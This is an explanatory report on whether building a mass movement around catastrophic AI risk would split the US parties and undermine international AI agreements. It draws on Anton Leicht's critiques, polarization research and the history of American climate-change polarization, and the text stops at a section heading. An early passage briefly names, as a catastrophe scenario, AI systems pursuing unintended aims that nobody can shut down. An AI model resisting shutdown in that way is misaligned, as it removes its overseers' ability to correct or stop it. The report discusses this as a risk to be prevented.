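# Would a mass movement on AI risk divide the parties and weaken international commitments?

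## What is the worry about making AI risk a mass cause?

People who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe disagree about how to get governments to act. For about a decade, most of them addressed a small audience of officials, technical experts and AI company staff. Since about 2023, a growing number have tried to build a popular movement, as environmentalists did. Critics, some of whom share the fear, expect such a movement to turn AI risk into a partisan issue in the United States, as happened with climate change. They also doubt that other countries would believe promises about AI from a country whose parties disagree about it.

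### Persuading a few people or organising many

Elite persuasion, which campaigners call the "inside game", means going directly to the people who write the rules or build the systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take the danger seriously. The money paid to train people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists among the results President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models, and parts of the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Trump administration later rescinded Biden's order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its Act.

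Mass mobilization means building public support and organising it into protest, lobbying and votes. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, the writer Anton Leicht describes the usual plan, which he opposes. Organisers find people who already have reservations about AI and teach them the arguments about safety (the field's name for work on preventing catastrophes). They bring them together in local groups and online, present them to politicians as a constituency, and call on them when a particular bill is at stake. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays popular YouTube creators to cover the subject. One such video drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn about 8,000. Activists have also held hunger strikes, and on 20 October 2026 the group Irreplaceable led a walkout across the United States. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze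 AI* lists the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United among the partners.

Apart from any question of party, there are practical arguments for both lobbying elites and building a mass movement. Lobbying officials is quicker than changing the minds of millions, and *Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, an online essay that leans towards the elite approach, points to biological weapons and asteroids as dangers that bureaucrats handled without popular demand. In favour of a mass movement, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper by the think tank CFG and two partners, argues that elites and institutions decide an issue when voters pay little attention to it. It forecast that, with a strong technology lobby and an administration friendly to the industry, policy would favour speed unless the public mobilized. Both camps are short of time. Gates (2026), in *AI safety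 grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that the chance to slow AI down will probably be short and that grassroots groups need money within weeks.

A campaign can lobby lawmakers and rally the public at the same time, as the British abolitionists did. But it is hard to keep the two separate, because if a popular movement makes AI risk a partisan issue, people who lobby quietly will have to deal with it as one too.

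### The catastrophe, and why it leads to agreements between states

In this debate, an AI catastrophe means harm on the scale of a whole civilisation, with human extinction as the worst case. It might happen in two main ways. People could lose control of AI systems that pursue unintended aims and that nobody can shut down, or people could deliberately use AI to cause mass harm, for instance by making a deadly virus. Lost jobs, data centers' water use and the copying of artists' work are separate complaints, although a popular movement is likely to attract people who care mainly about those.

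Experts disagree about how real the danger is. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. By September, when public attention surged, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI were all calling for more government oversight, as Colvin (2026) reported in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*. That month a researcher resigned from Anthropic, accusing the laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that the accusation was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The political question is what different ways of campaigning would lead to, whatever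 the true size of the risk.

Many people who take the risk seriously think that no country can reduce it alone. Companies in both the United States and China build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and an engineered virus or a runaway system would cross borders. A state that slows its own companies would also lose ground to rivals that carry on. In a Politico poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind, as Goddard (2026) noted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.

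An agreement could change this calculation, because each state would hold back on condition that the other did. It works only if each expects the other to keep its word. Suppose, for illustration, that two rival governments each value mutual restraint at 4, racing ahead while the other holds back at 3, a race between them at 2, and holding back alone at 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival keeps its promise, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above two thirds. Below that, both governments race, even though both would prefer the agreement. A government that valued a lead above mutual restraint would race whatever its rival promised. A promise that other states expect a country to keep, including after a change of government, is called a credible commitment.

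### Salience, sorting and polarization

Salience is how much attention and weight voters give an issue. It differs from opinion, since most people can favour a policy without considering it when they vote. Pollsters usually measure salience by asking people what the most important problem facing the country is. The answers shift with events, and Good Authority, a political science site, notes that some researchers doubt how well they predict votes. In 2025 Americans broadly supported strong rules on AI but ranked the subject low among public issues. A year later, 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026). That is a large change, but the figure combines AI with data centers, which people also oppose for local reasons, so it doesn't measure how many voters were thinking of a catastrophe.

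Partisan sorting is the process by which supporters of each party come to hold their party's position on an issue, so that party predicts opinion. Take two electorates, each with 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, voting on a proposal to limit frontier AI:

| | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | All voters in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted electorate | 60 | 60 | 120 of 200 (60%) |
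| Sorted electorate | 95 | 25 | 120 of 200 (60%) |

A poll that reported only the total would find no difference between the two electorates. But a Republican politician who backs the limit pleases most Republican voters in the unsorted electorate and offends three quarters of them in the sorted one. The top row can become the bottom row without anyone changing their mind, if 35 Republicans who favour the limit trade parties with 35 Democrats who oppose it. The same result follows if people keep their party and change their opinion, which the political scientist Morris Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, considers more common on the evidence so far.

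Ideological polarization means that the parties' policy positions grow further apart. Sorting automatically produces some of this. In the example, it widens the gap between Democrats and Republicans from zero to 70 points. The gap can also grow because the positions themselves change, as when one party goes from favouring safety tests to demanding a halt while the other goes from doubting the tests to opposing every rule.

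Scholars disagree about how far this has gone among ordinary Americans. In *Has the American Public Polarized?*, Fiorina uses a stricter test, under which a public polarizes when people move from the middle to the extremes. Congress and party activists meet that test. On a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, the average distance between Democratic and Republican activists doubled between 1972 and 2012, from about 1.5 points to 3. Fiorina finds no such trend in the general public. Another political scientist, Alan Abramowitz, had rejected this line of argument in *America's Polarized Public* (The American Interest, 2013), arguing that sorting and polarization are two sides of one phenomenon and reach well beyond a small minority of activists. The disagreement is partly about terms, but both scholars accept that the parties' supporters now differ more than they did.

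Affective polarization is growing dislike of the other party and its supporters. It can rise without any new disagreement about policy. Fiorina (2024), in *What About Affective Polarization?*, quotes Shanto Iyengar and coauthors as saying that it is largely distinct from the ideological divide. Affective polarization matters for AI because people who dislike a party have a reason to reject a proposal once it becomes associated with that party.

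People learn which party owns an issue from party cues, signals from a party's leaders about which side its supporters should be on. In an experiment described in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, the political scientist Rachel Myrick (2026) gave 4,000 Americans imaginary foreign crises before the 2024 election and told half of them that Kamala Harris was president and half that Donald Trump was. People tended to approve of a response when it came from their own party's president and to disapprove of the same response when it came from the other party's.

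### The four claims

With these terms the worry becomes a chain, in which each claim takes the earlier ones for granted:

1. Mobilization raises the salience of AI risk.
2. One party adopts the cause and the other rejects it.
3. Voters follow their parties.
4. Other states then doubt that the country's promises on AI will outlast an election.

The argument that salience leads to party conflict rests on politicians' incentives. When few voters care about an issue, a legislator can work on it with the other party at little political risk. Once votes depend on it, politicians can gain by taking a side, and if one party has already claimed the cause, the other may gain by opposing it. Counter-mobilization, which is organised opposition that forms in response to a campaign, can speed this up. It is often funded by those who would lose out if the campaign succeeded.

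Past cases make it reasonable to guess that voters would follow. Fiorina concludes from the research that politicians and activists sort first and the attentive public later. On abortion, delegates to the two parties' conventions had begun to diverge before the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, but ordinary Democrats and Republicans did not diverge until after 1992. The average American's view hardly changed over four decades. The case supports the claim that voters follow politicians and activists, but it also suggests that they can take a long time to do so.

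The last claim is that division between the parties weakens international commitments. Myrick argues that democracies have usually been reliable partners because their leaders answer to voters, legislatures and opposition parties, and that polarization weakens these restraints. Presidents who cannot get two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty turn to executive agreements, which do not need that vote and are easier for a successor to leave. If only one of two evenly matched parties would keep a promise on AI, the promise has roughly an even chance of surviving the next presidential election. In the invented example above, the other government would not hold back at those odds.

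### How the chain can fail

Even if each of the four claims is fairly likely, all four together may be unlikely. If each has a 70% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 24%.

Campaigns may not catch on. CFG and its partners judged in 2025 that messages about extinction had not produced sustained mobilization. AI may also become a prominent issue for other reasons, such as job losses or a new data center nearby. The parties might then divide over AI even without a movement.

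A prominent issue need not divide the parties from each other either. Both may adopt it, or each may be split internally. In Michigan's 2026 Senate race, the Democratic and Republican nominees both called for some kind of slowdown. Steve Bannon on the right and Bernie Sanders on the left both endorsed a declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI.

If party leaders do take opposite sides, their voters may follow slowly or not at all. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, stress that the influence of party cues varies dramatically across contexts. A long-standing theory holds that people use these cues as mental shortcuts, so the cues' influence should depend on how much people know about a policy or how hard they think about it. Earlier tests of that prediction gave mixed results. Fiorina notes that even on abortion, ordinary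 partisans remain much less sorted by party than politicians.

Foreign governments could still trust a country whose public is divided by party. They might see that both parties gain from the agreement, or that leaving it would harm the country. Myrick points out that Congress still cooperates across party lines on sanctions, defence spending and technological competition, despite its other divisions.

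A country can also abandon an agreement when none of the four claims holds. A president may withdraw from an agreement on an issue that few voters follow because an industry lobbied against it or because the rival cheated first. The terms may also become outdated as the technology changes. Leicht gives the example of a movement built around a fixed limit on the computing power used to train a model, a demand that changes in AI had made basically unworkable by 2025. A treaty with the same limit would have had the same problem, and a government of either party might have withdrawn from it.

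## Who thinks a mass movement would split the parties, and who disagrees?

Most people in this debate want stronger rules on frontier AI, but they disagree about how a mass movement would affect the chances of getting them. The debate has taken place mainly in newsletters, news reports and online forums, and both sides rely more on historical comparisons and political judgement than on studies. Anton Leicht, the best-known critic of a movement, objects mostly for reasons that have little to do with the parties.

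### Leicht's case against building a movement

Leicht expects other causes to take over a movement about catastrophic AI risk. Most people who support AI regulation do so because they worry about jobs or the environment, or distrust technology companies. Arguments about losing control of AI are complicated and have not caught on as a political platform, so organisers would have to recruit people through those grievances. The recruits would then pull the movement towards goals that are easier to explain and to win.

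Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, calls this attitude a kind of "anti-politics". In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, McCoy argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that whichever constituencies organise will shape the result. The article also cites a 2025 Seismic poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, and concludes that the cause may need partners to get onto the agenda at all. But the same poll also supports Leicht's view, because partners can easily drop a concern that their own supporters rank last.

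Leicht also thinks a movement would struggle to change its demands when they went out of date, as the fixed computing limit had by 2025. Activists tend to see a new demand as a betrayal, and they would have no agreed measure of progress to justify it. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without losing their purpose, but nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht's example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one demand but could not carry them over to another issue. One reader drew the opposite lesson, because much of that coalition later regrouped around new demands, but still doubted that such movements produce good policy.

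Organised support might also look manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Leicht credits this partly to opposition from Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, which other politicians took to be genuine. If safety donors had spent the previous year organising the populist right, supporters of the ban could have dismissed that opposition as bought. The usual reply is that a vote counts no matter who persuaded the voter. Leicht answers that politicians value an anti-AI movement's 5,000 votes as a sign of a much wider mood, not for the votes themselves, and that people recruited by donors are a poor sign of that mood. This objection weakens when polls and elections measure the wider mood directly.

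The last objection concerns experts. Few people know the technical arguments about AI risk, so Leicht expects a movement's worst moments to affect how everyone sees the field. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Unlike Leicht, Transformer suggested that the attack may have resulted from raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn anger into political action.

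Protest researchers call the confrontational part of a movement its "radical flank", which can help or harm the moderates. Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactic, but Social Change Lab, based on its research, credits the protests with raising the profile of home insulation and helping moderate groups win policy changes. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when people see the two as clearly separate, but he doubts people would see them that way in AI, where the same donors may fund both.

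### Narrow groups as an alternative

Leicht wants a mixture of organisations that each speak for a particular group on a particular issue, instead of a single broad movement. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that made progress on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Unions could do the same on work, and artists on copyright. Other causes could not easily capture these organisations, because each would already have a cause of its own, and the organisations' mistakes would do less damage to safety researchers. The organisations could still lend political support in a fight over a particular bill.

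John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, thinks the field already consists of "islands" and needs something to connect them. Leicht's plan also has a gap. A group of artists has good reason to campaign on copyright, but no particular reason to campaign for an agreement with China on frontier AI. For that, Leicht relies on officials and experts working away from public attention.

### Where the parties come in

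All of these problems could arise even if the parties agreed about AI. Leicht only partly makes the argument that a movement would split them. In an April 2025 interview, *the political economy of ai*, he said that if AI caused major job losses or some other harm, Democrats could easily blame the administration's light regulation and its ties to technology companies. In that case the harm and the parties' own incentives would divide the country, with or without a movement.

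By spring 2026, Leicht was describing a split within each party instead. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to stop data center construction, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had expressed sympathy with their concerns. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht called this a "horseshoe", an alliance between the outer wings of the two parties that puts off the moderates in both. He noted that Sanders and Hawley had also agreed on capping credit card interest, with little success. The Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the data center bill within hours. If Leicht is right, such splits could defeat the cause in Congress even if the parties never took opposite sides on it.

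Leicht makes his most direct argument about international agreements in the same essay. He argues that the members of such a coalition would want a halt for many reasons, most of them domestic. They could assemble a majority for a halt at home long before diplomats had finished a treaty, and with presidential primaries approaching, they would settle for that. The money, chips and researchers would then move to another country. Leicht therefore thinks a partial success would be worse than failure, even for people who care only about preventing catastrophe.

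The reply *contra leicht on ai pauses* predicts that the national security establishment would strongly oppose a halt by the United States alone, and that the president would then veto it or negotiate an international one. According to the reply, it is odd to imagine that safety advocates would have enough power to make a halt popular but too little to influence its terms. It also argues that an anti-AI movement is coming anyway, so safety advocates should join and steer it.

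Leicht replied in the comments that he agreed the movement would happen, but that attaching catastrophic risk to it would damage that cause without changing the movement much. He also thought the prediction about national security officials was too specific to rely on, because it required them to be strong enough to delay a popular law for months or years during talks, yet unable or unwilling to stop it. Neither side offered a past case in which a coalition won a national halt and then had to turn it into a treaty.

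In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht gives a more general reason for keeping some subjects out of public debate. He argues that once many voters care about AI, politicians attach it to whatever message they already have. Support for a policy then depends on the economy or on feelings about Donald Trump, regardless of the policy's merits. Leicht accepts this for issues such as job losses, where large reforms need public pressure. But he would delay public attention to frontier safety rules and international treaties because they need precision. Donors from both the industry and the safety field could help by encouraging politicians to talk about other issues.

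Leicht admits that the democratic objection to this plan troubles him. He answers that elected representatives should have a chance to work out a solution, and that voters can judge the record at the next presidential election. Opponents reply that people have a right to a say before then over a danger to their own families. They also doubt that quiet bargaining can work against companies that spend heavily to prevent regulation. Leicht thinks it is rational for advocates to go public when the industry rejects every compromise, so he urges companies to compromise first. It may already be too late to keep the issue quiet. In August 2026, ChinaTalk's *how ai becomes a political crisis* introduced an interview with him by remarking that the salience of AI felt really different from six months earlier.

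### Keeping to one cause

Some people who want public campaigning think careful campaigners can keep both parties open to it. They have studied climate change in the United States as a warning, because the parties split over it even though protecting the planet for future generations was about as universal a message as a campaign could have. They say industries that faced carbon taxes and drilling limits paid to present the cause as left-wing, and the proposed remedies resembled policies the left already favoured. Climate activists then took up many other causes, so a conservative who worried about the climate seemed to be joining a whole political programme.

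They advise taking positions on issues that bear directly on dangerous AI, including licences, chip exports and treaties, and staying out of other disputes. Arguing about unrelated issues would make the danger from AI seem less urgent. They also recommend finding champions in both parties and giving conservatives their own reasons to care. Some would stay on good terms with campaigns about bias in AI systems but remain separate from them, because many Americans associate those campaigns with the left.

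PauseAI US applies a version of this rule to its proposals, but it accepts anyone who supports them, whatever their reason for worrying about AI. Felix de Simone, its organising director, who began his career in environmental policy, told Transformer that the group must avoid what happened to climate change "at all costs".

Sherman would go much further and recruit parents, people who oppose data centers and anyone else with a complaint about AI. McCoy thinks that warnings about extinction will not bring hundreds of people to a protest, but that concerns about jobs, surveillance and children will. A reader commenting on the Transformer article warns that these tactics could make the fight explicitly partisan, and that a purely left-wing movement would not sway a right-wing administration. The reader believes that populist conservatives would respond to the prospect of living on state payments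 with no way to get ahead through hard work, and points out that Trump's supporters helped resist Senator Mike Lee's attempt to sell land. If the reader is right, a coalition can be broad without belonging to the left, but it has to choose its additional causes with conservatives in mind.

Even by its supporters' account of climate politics, message discipline has limits. Leaders can control their official demands and their own posts, but not their opponents' advertising, and a larger movement has more members who say what they like. If industry spending did most of the damage to the climate cause, staying silent on housing policy would protect the AI cause only a little.

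### Campaigning despite the risk

Other organisers accept that a movement might go wrong but think having none would be worse. When a critic doubted whether environmentalism had done more good than harm, Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, replied that the critic was favouring the status quo, although AI's present course was the riskier option. He cited the abolitionists, the suffragettes and the civil rights movement as counterexamples, but admitted that the two of them could trade such comparisons all day.

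PauseAI's organisers argue that an organised constituency gives legislators a reason to act. Without one, a legislator may find an expert's briefing convincing and still do nothing, because acting would mean a fight with a rich industry and no voter has asked for it. Opponents of regulation are already organised. In August 2025, investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political spending groups with more than $100 million, to back candidates who share its pro-AI agenda and oppose those who don't. Efforts to build a popular movement were then still at an early stage, so keeping the cause small would not have prevented this opposition.

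The forum writer garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, disputes that partisan support damages a popular cause. garrison argues that when a party takes up something most people want, the party looks better without making the cause look worse, and the policy's opponents suffer. Trump retreated on tariffs and on what garrison calls the occupation of Minneapolis, under intense partisan criticism, because the policies were unpopular. President Biden's border policy was also unpopular, and Republican attacks did not push him towards looser controls. When Sanders opposed Flock cameras, which record passing cars, many people on the right said they disliked him but agreed.

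On this view, campaigners should welcome people with large audiences, many of whom are partisan, and should fund groups on the right as well as the left. Trump may be the only person who could bring about a freeze on frontier development, and garrison thinks that only much higher salience would move him. According to the post, support from the left would not cause hostility from the right on an issue as popular as aggressive regulation of AI companies now is.

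The examples show that partisan criticism does not always make a president refuse to back down. But they are a few selected cases, and the retreat on tariffs doesn't fit AI very well. Tariffs alarmed investors, so investors and Trump's critics both wanted him to retreat. With a freeze on AI, investors would oppose what the critics wanted, and garrison expects it to be exceedingly difficult to get Trump to do something he thinks will hurt the market. The argument is also about winning a decision from one president, while an international agreement would need his successors to keep it.

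### One supportive party or two indifferent ones

Another argument is that even if the parties split, that would still be an improvement, partly because a cause that offends nobody is easy to ignore. If neither party takes AI risk seriously, no election result will lead to strong rules, but if one does, strong rules become possible roughly half of the time. That party can also press for small administrative changes when it is out of power.

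The argument depends on what the other party would do. Suppose, for illustration, that a committed party in office would achieve 10 units of safety and an indifferent one none. With one committed party and even odds at each election, the average would be 5. If the split also made the other party hostile, so that it undid 4 units when in office, the average would fall to 3. That is better than nothing, but the country would be worse off than without the split if quiet persuasion could have got 4 units out of either party. The two camps disagree about how much safety quiet persuasion would achieve. Leicht thinks that modest rules on transparency and auditing are within reach, while many supporters of a pause consider such rules far too weak to matter much.

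This arithmetic leaves out agreements between states, which are worth little unless they survive a change of government.

Campaigners could also try to win over both parties from the inside. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, a forum post from August 2026, predicts that general election candidates will adopt cautious language about AI by default, so the real choice would come in the primaries, which will be open in both parties. The post recommends spending the time until the end of 2027 finding concerned candidates or persuading existing ones. If that worked in both parties, the plan wouldn't depend on which one wins. But campaigners would have to get involved in both parties' politics, which many advocates of a strictly non-partisan campaign hope to avoid.

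### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

- Did climate change become a party issue mainly because activists took on other causes, or because industries and politicians had their own reasons to divide the public?
- Does campaigning drive away supporters of the other party, or does it mostly raise attention?
- When one party adopts a popular demand on AI, do the other party's voters keep supporting it?
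- Would AI become a party issue at about the same time without a movement?
- Can people who join over jobs or data centers be persuaded to support an international agreement on frontier AI?
- Would a party that did not own the cause ignore it in office, or work to undo what the other party had done?
- How much support from both parties do other governments need to see before they rely on an American promise?

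## How did climate change become a party issue in the United States?

Both sides of the argument about an AI movement cite American climate politics as a warning. In 1997, Republican and Democratic voters gave pollsters nearly the same answers about global warming. By 2010 they were about 40 points apart, and the gap has since grown. Politicians divided before their voters did, and the largest climate protests came after both groups had divided.

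### How the gap grew

Since 1997 the polling company Gallup has asked Americans when the effects of global warming will begin. The table shows how many said the effects had already begun. The figures up to 2016 come from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016), and those for March 2026 come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap | Events around that time |
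|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48% | 52% | 4 points | Senate passes the Byrd–Hagel resolution 95–0; governments agree the Kyoto Protocol |
| 2001 | 49% | 61% | 12 points | George W. Bush takes office after defeating Al Gore |
| 2008 | 42% | 76% | 34 points | Gore and the UN's climate panel have just shared the Nobel Peace Prize |
| 2010 | 29% | 70% | 41 points | Waxman–Markey bill has passed the House; Tea Party is growing |
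| 2016 | 41% | 75% | 34 points | Barack Obama's last full year as president |
| 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 points | Congress has partly repealed the 2022 climate law |

Each poll covers about 1,000 adults, so one party's figure for a single year may be off by five points or more. *Climate-Change Views*, an earlier report by Dunlap for Gallup, gives the 1997 figures as 47% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats, also no real gap.

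Over the whole period, the share of Democrats who believed the effects of warming had begun rose by 30 points, while the share of Republicans fell by 20. Among all adults, the share still rose, from 48% to 61%. The parties' voters are now even further apart on the cause of warming. Between 2001 and 2026, the share who blamed human activities rose from 72% to 90% among Democrats and fell from 52% to 28% among Republicans.

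The parties' voters also disagree about policy. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,524 adults in March 2026 for *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026). 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans supported more federal action, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). In the ten years that Pew has asked the question, the gap has always been at least 51 points.

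### From Kyoto to the Tea Party

In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution opposing any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without limiting those of developing countries over the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Its sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. That December, governments meeting in Kyoto agreed on roughly the kind of treaty the resolution opposed. President Clinton's administration signed it but never asked the Senate to approve it.

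The United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the first climate treaty with binding emission limits, before its voters had split along party lines over climate change. Senators of both parties objected to costs that competitors such as China would not share. An agreement on frontier AI could fail because of the same objection, even if voters in both parties agreed about the danger.

Al Gore, Clinton's vice president and the Democratic candidate for president in 2000, was the best-known supporter of action on the climate. His film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006 and won an Academy Award the next year. Gore's prominence alone does not seem to have driven Republicans away from the issue, because their concern grew around that time. The share of Republicans who thought warming had begun rose from 41% in 2005 to 46% in 2007, and the share who worried a great deal about it rose from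 15% in 2004 to 24% in 2007.

The sharpest drop among Republicans came afterwards, from 46% in 2007 to 29% in 2010. In those years Obama won the presidency and Democrats in Congress tried to pass a national climate law. Their Waxman–Markey bill would have capped the country's greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It passed the House by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009 but failed in the Senate the following year.

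The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement against Obama's policies, made the bill one of its targets. Dunlap and colleagues describe how groups such as Americans for Prosperity, backed by the industrialists Charles and David Koch, turned general anger at the government into opposition to climate policy. Republican leaders had already met for dinner on the evening of Obama's inauguration to plan how to undermine his administration. They would probably have fought a major Democratic bill on almost any subject.

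The recession also reduced concern. The share of Democrats who believed warming had begun fell from 76% to 70% between 2008 and 2010, so party conflict cannot explain the whole decline among Republicans.

### Politicians divided before voters

Environmental protection once had support in both parties. Richard Nixon, a Republican, worked with a Democratic Congress and signed several of the main environmental laws. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan's administration began to describe environmental rules as a burden on business.

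The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress on their votes. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* uses these scores to show that party has mattered increasingly in these votes since the late 1970s. Dunlap notes that the gap between the parties was modest until Republicans won the House in 1994, then widened greatly over the following decade. Among the public, Democrats were only about 10 points more likely than Republicans to want higher environmental spending until the mid-1990s.

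AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* dates the Republican turn against environmentalism to the years after 1990. In 1992, George H. W. Bush's administration supported the United Nations' framework convention on climate change, and the Senate approved it without a roll-call vote. According to the history, Britain's Conservative Party, which also favoured small government, continued to support environmentalism. Distrust of regulation therefore made the American split easier but not inevitable. The voting scores show the parties beginning to diverge earlier, but they could have differed increasingly on individual bills while still agreeing on a treaty that required little.

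Voters then seem to have learned their party's position from politicians. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. Party became a better predictor of environmental concern over those twenty years, especially on global warming, but voters divided by party only as they gained information and became familiar with what political leaders were saying.

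McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, found a similar pattern in ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010. Among Democrats, 59% of those without a college degree and 79% of those with one thought warming had begun, compared with 40% and 45% among Republicans. Republicans who said they understood the issue very well were less likely to think so than other Republicans (37% versus 44%). The gap between the parties was largest among people who were educated or felt well informed, but it should have been smallest among them if ignorance had been its main cause.

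McCright and Dunlap also tested whether the divide reflected changes in the age, income, religion or education of each party's supporters. After they allowed for those differences, party still became a stronger predictor of opinion over the decade. They measured the growth of the divide but did not test whose messages caused it.

### What moved the voters

Researchers give three main explanations. Prominent Democrats may have put Republicans off the issue, Republican leaders may have taught their supporters to doubt climate change, and companies and conservative groups may have organised efforts to spread doubt. Researchers cannot separate these explanations simply by comparing dates, because all three kinds of activity tend to increase together. When a climate bill is before Congress, for example, Democrats promote it, Republicans attack it, and industries that would lose money spend to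 stop it.

The argument that organised denial divided the parties rests mainly on the history of the campaign. According to McCright and Dunlap, conservative foundations and think tanks began to challenge climate science in the early 1990s, with support from oil and coal companies. They promoted a small number of scientists who rejected the mainstream view. Journalists who felt obliged to report both sides then gave those scientists far more attention than their standing in the field justified. This history shows that the campaign existed and got into the news, but not how many Republicans changed their minds because of it.

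Surveys offer some evidence that conservative media weakened belief in global warming. Common Dreams (2013) reported on researchers who surveyed over 1,000 Americans in 2008 and 2011. People who used more conservative media, specifically Fox News and Rush Limbaugh's radio show, tended to trust scientists less, and those who trusted scientists less tended to believe less in warming. Part of this link may exist because people who already distrusted scientists preferred those programmes.

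Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, put more weight on cues from Democrats. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, by quarter from 2001 to 2014 and by year from 1986. They then used software to classify news coverage and compared changes in scepticism with changes in the messages people were likely to hear. Scepticism, including among Republicans, followed cues from party politicians, and the link was strongest for cues from Democrats. To test whether cues could cause such a change, they also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online.

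According to the introduction to the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* on the causes of climate denial, there is little evidence that the misinformation campaign reached the public directly. Conservative outlets had a mixed record on climate change, according to a Breakthrough Institute essay. Republicans were overwhelmingly exposed to warnings about the climate, but from politicians they opposed.

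Their critics can reply that industry could influence voters indirectly, by persuading, funding or threatening Republican politicians, whose opposition would then reach voters through the news. By 2010, according to McCright and Dunlap, scepticism about climate change had become a test that Republican candidates had to pass. A count of misinformation in news stories would miss most of this indirect influence, as well as the effect of donors on which candidates ran.

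Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared views on climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more sceptical about climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. This suggests that they were picking up their climate doubts from political debate rather than from a general distrust of science.

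Tesler also found that in the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a party issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. Of the countries Tesler compared, the United States was the only one where interest in politics predicted both more doubt among conservatives and more belief among liberals. A survey experiment suggested that Americans would be less sceptical if more Republicans in Congress accepted human-caused warming.

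One prominent Republican's support for climate laws was not enough to win over the party's voters. John McCain, the party's presidential nominee in 2008, had proposed laws to cut carbon emissions, and Dunlap wondered at the time whether Republican voters would move towards his position. The share of them who thought warming had begun fell from 42% before that campaign to 32% in March 2009. By then McCain had lost, and most other Republican leaders were giving voters the opposite signal.

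Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, studied what changed nationwide concern about climate change between 2002 and 2010. Messages from political leaders and the state of the economy had the largest effects. Media coverage also mattered, but it largely followed those two influences. Publicising scientific findings had a minimal effect, and extreme weather had none. A longer analysis, which uses 74 surveys and runs to 2013, finds that weather and campaigning by advocacy groups also affect concern. Its results are tentative because it tries to separate many influences using only about 50 quarterly readings.

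A summary for the Scholars Strategy Network concluded that education would not be enough and that climate campaigners had to mobilize. This finding supports the case for an AI movement, since it suggests that organized campaigning can raise concern. But it is about concern across the whole country, which can rise while the parties move apart, as it did on climate change.

These studies are better evidence that politicians helped make climate change a party issue than of exactly how to divide the blame between the parties. Industry's influence was probably large but came mostly through Republican politics. An AI campaign risks the backlash that Merkley and Stecula describe even if it never takes a side. A few famous Democratic supporters could make the cause look Democratic to Republicans who had never heard of PauseAI. Tesler's results suggest that the remedy is visible agreement from many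 Republican leaders.

### Protest came after the split

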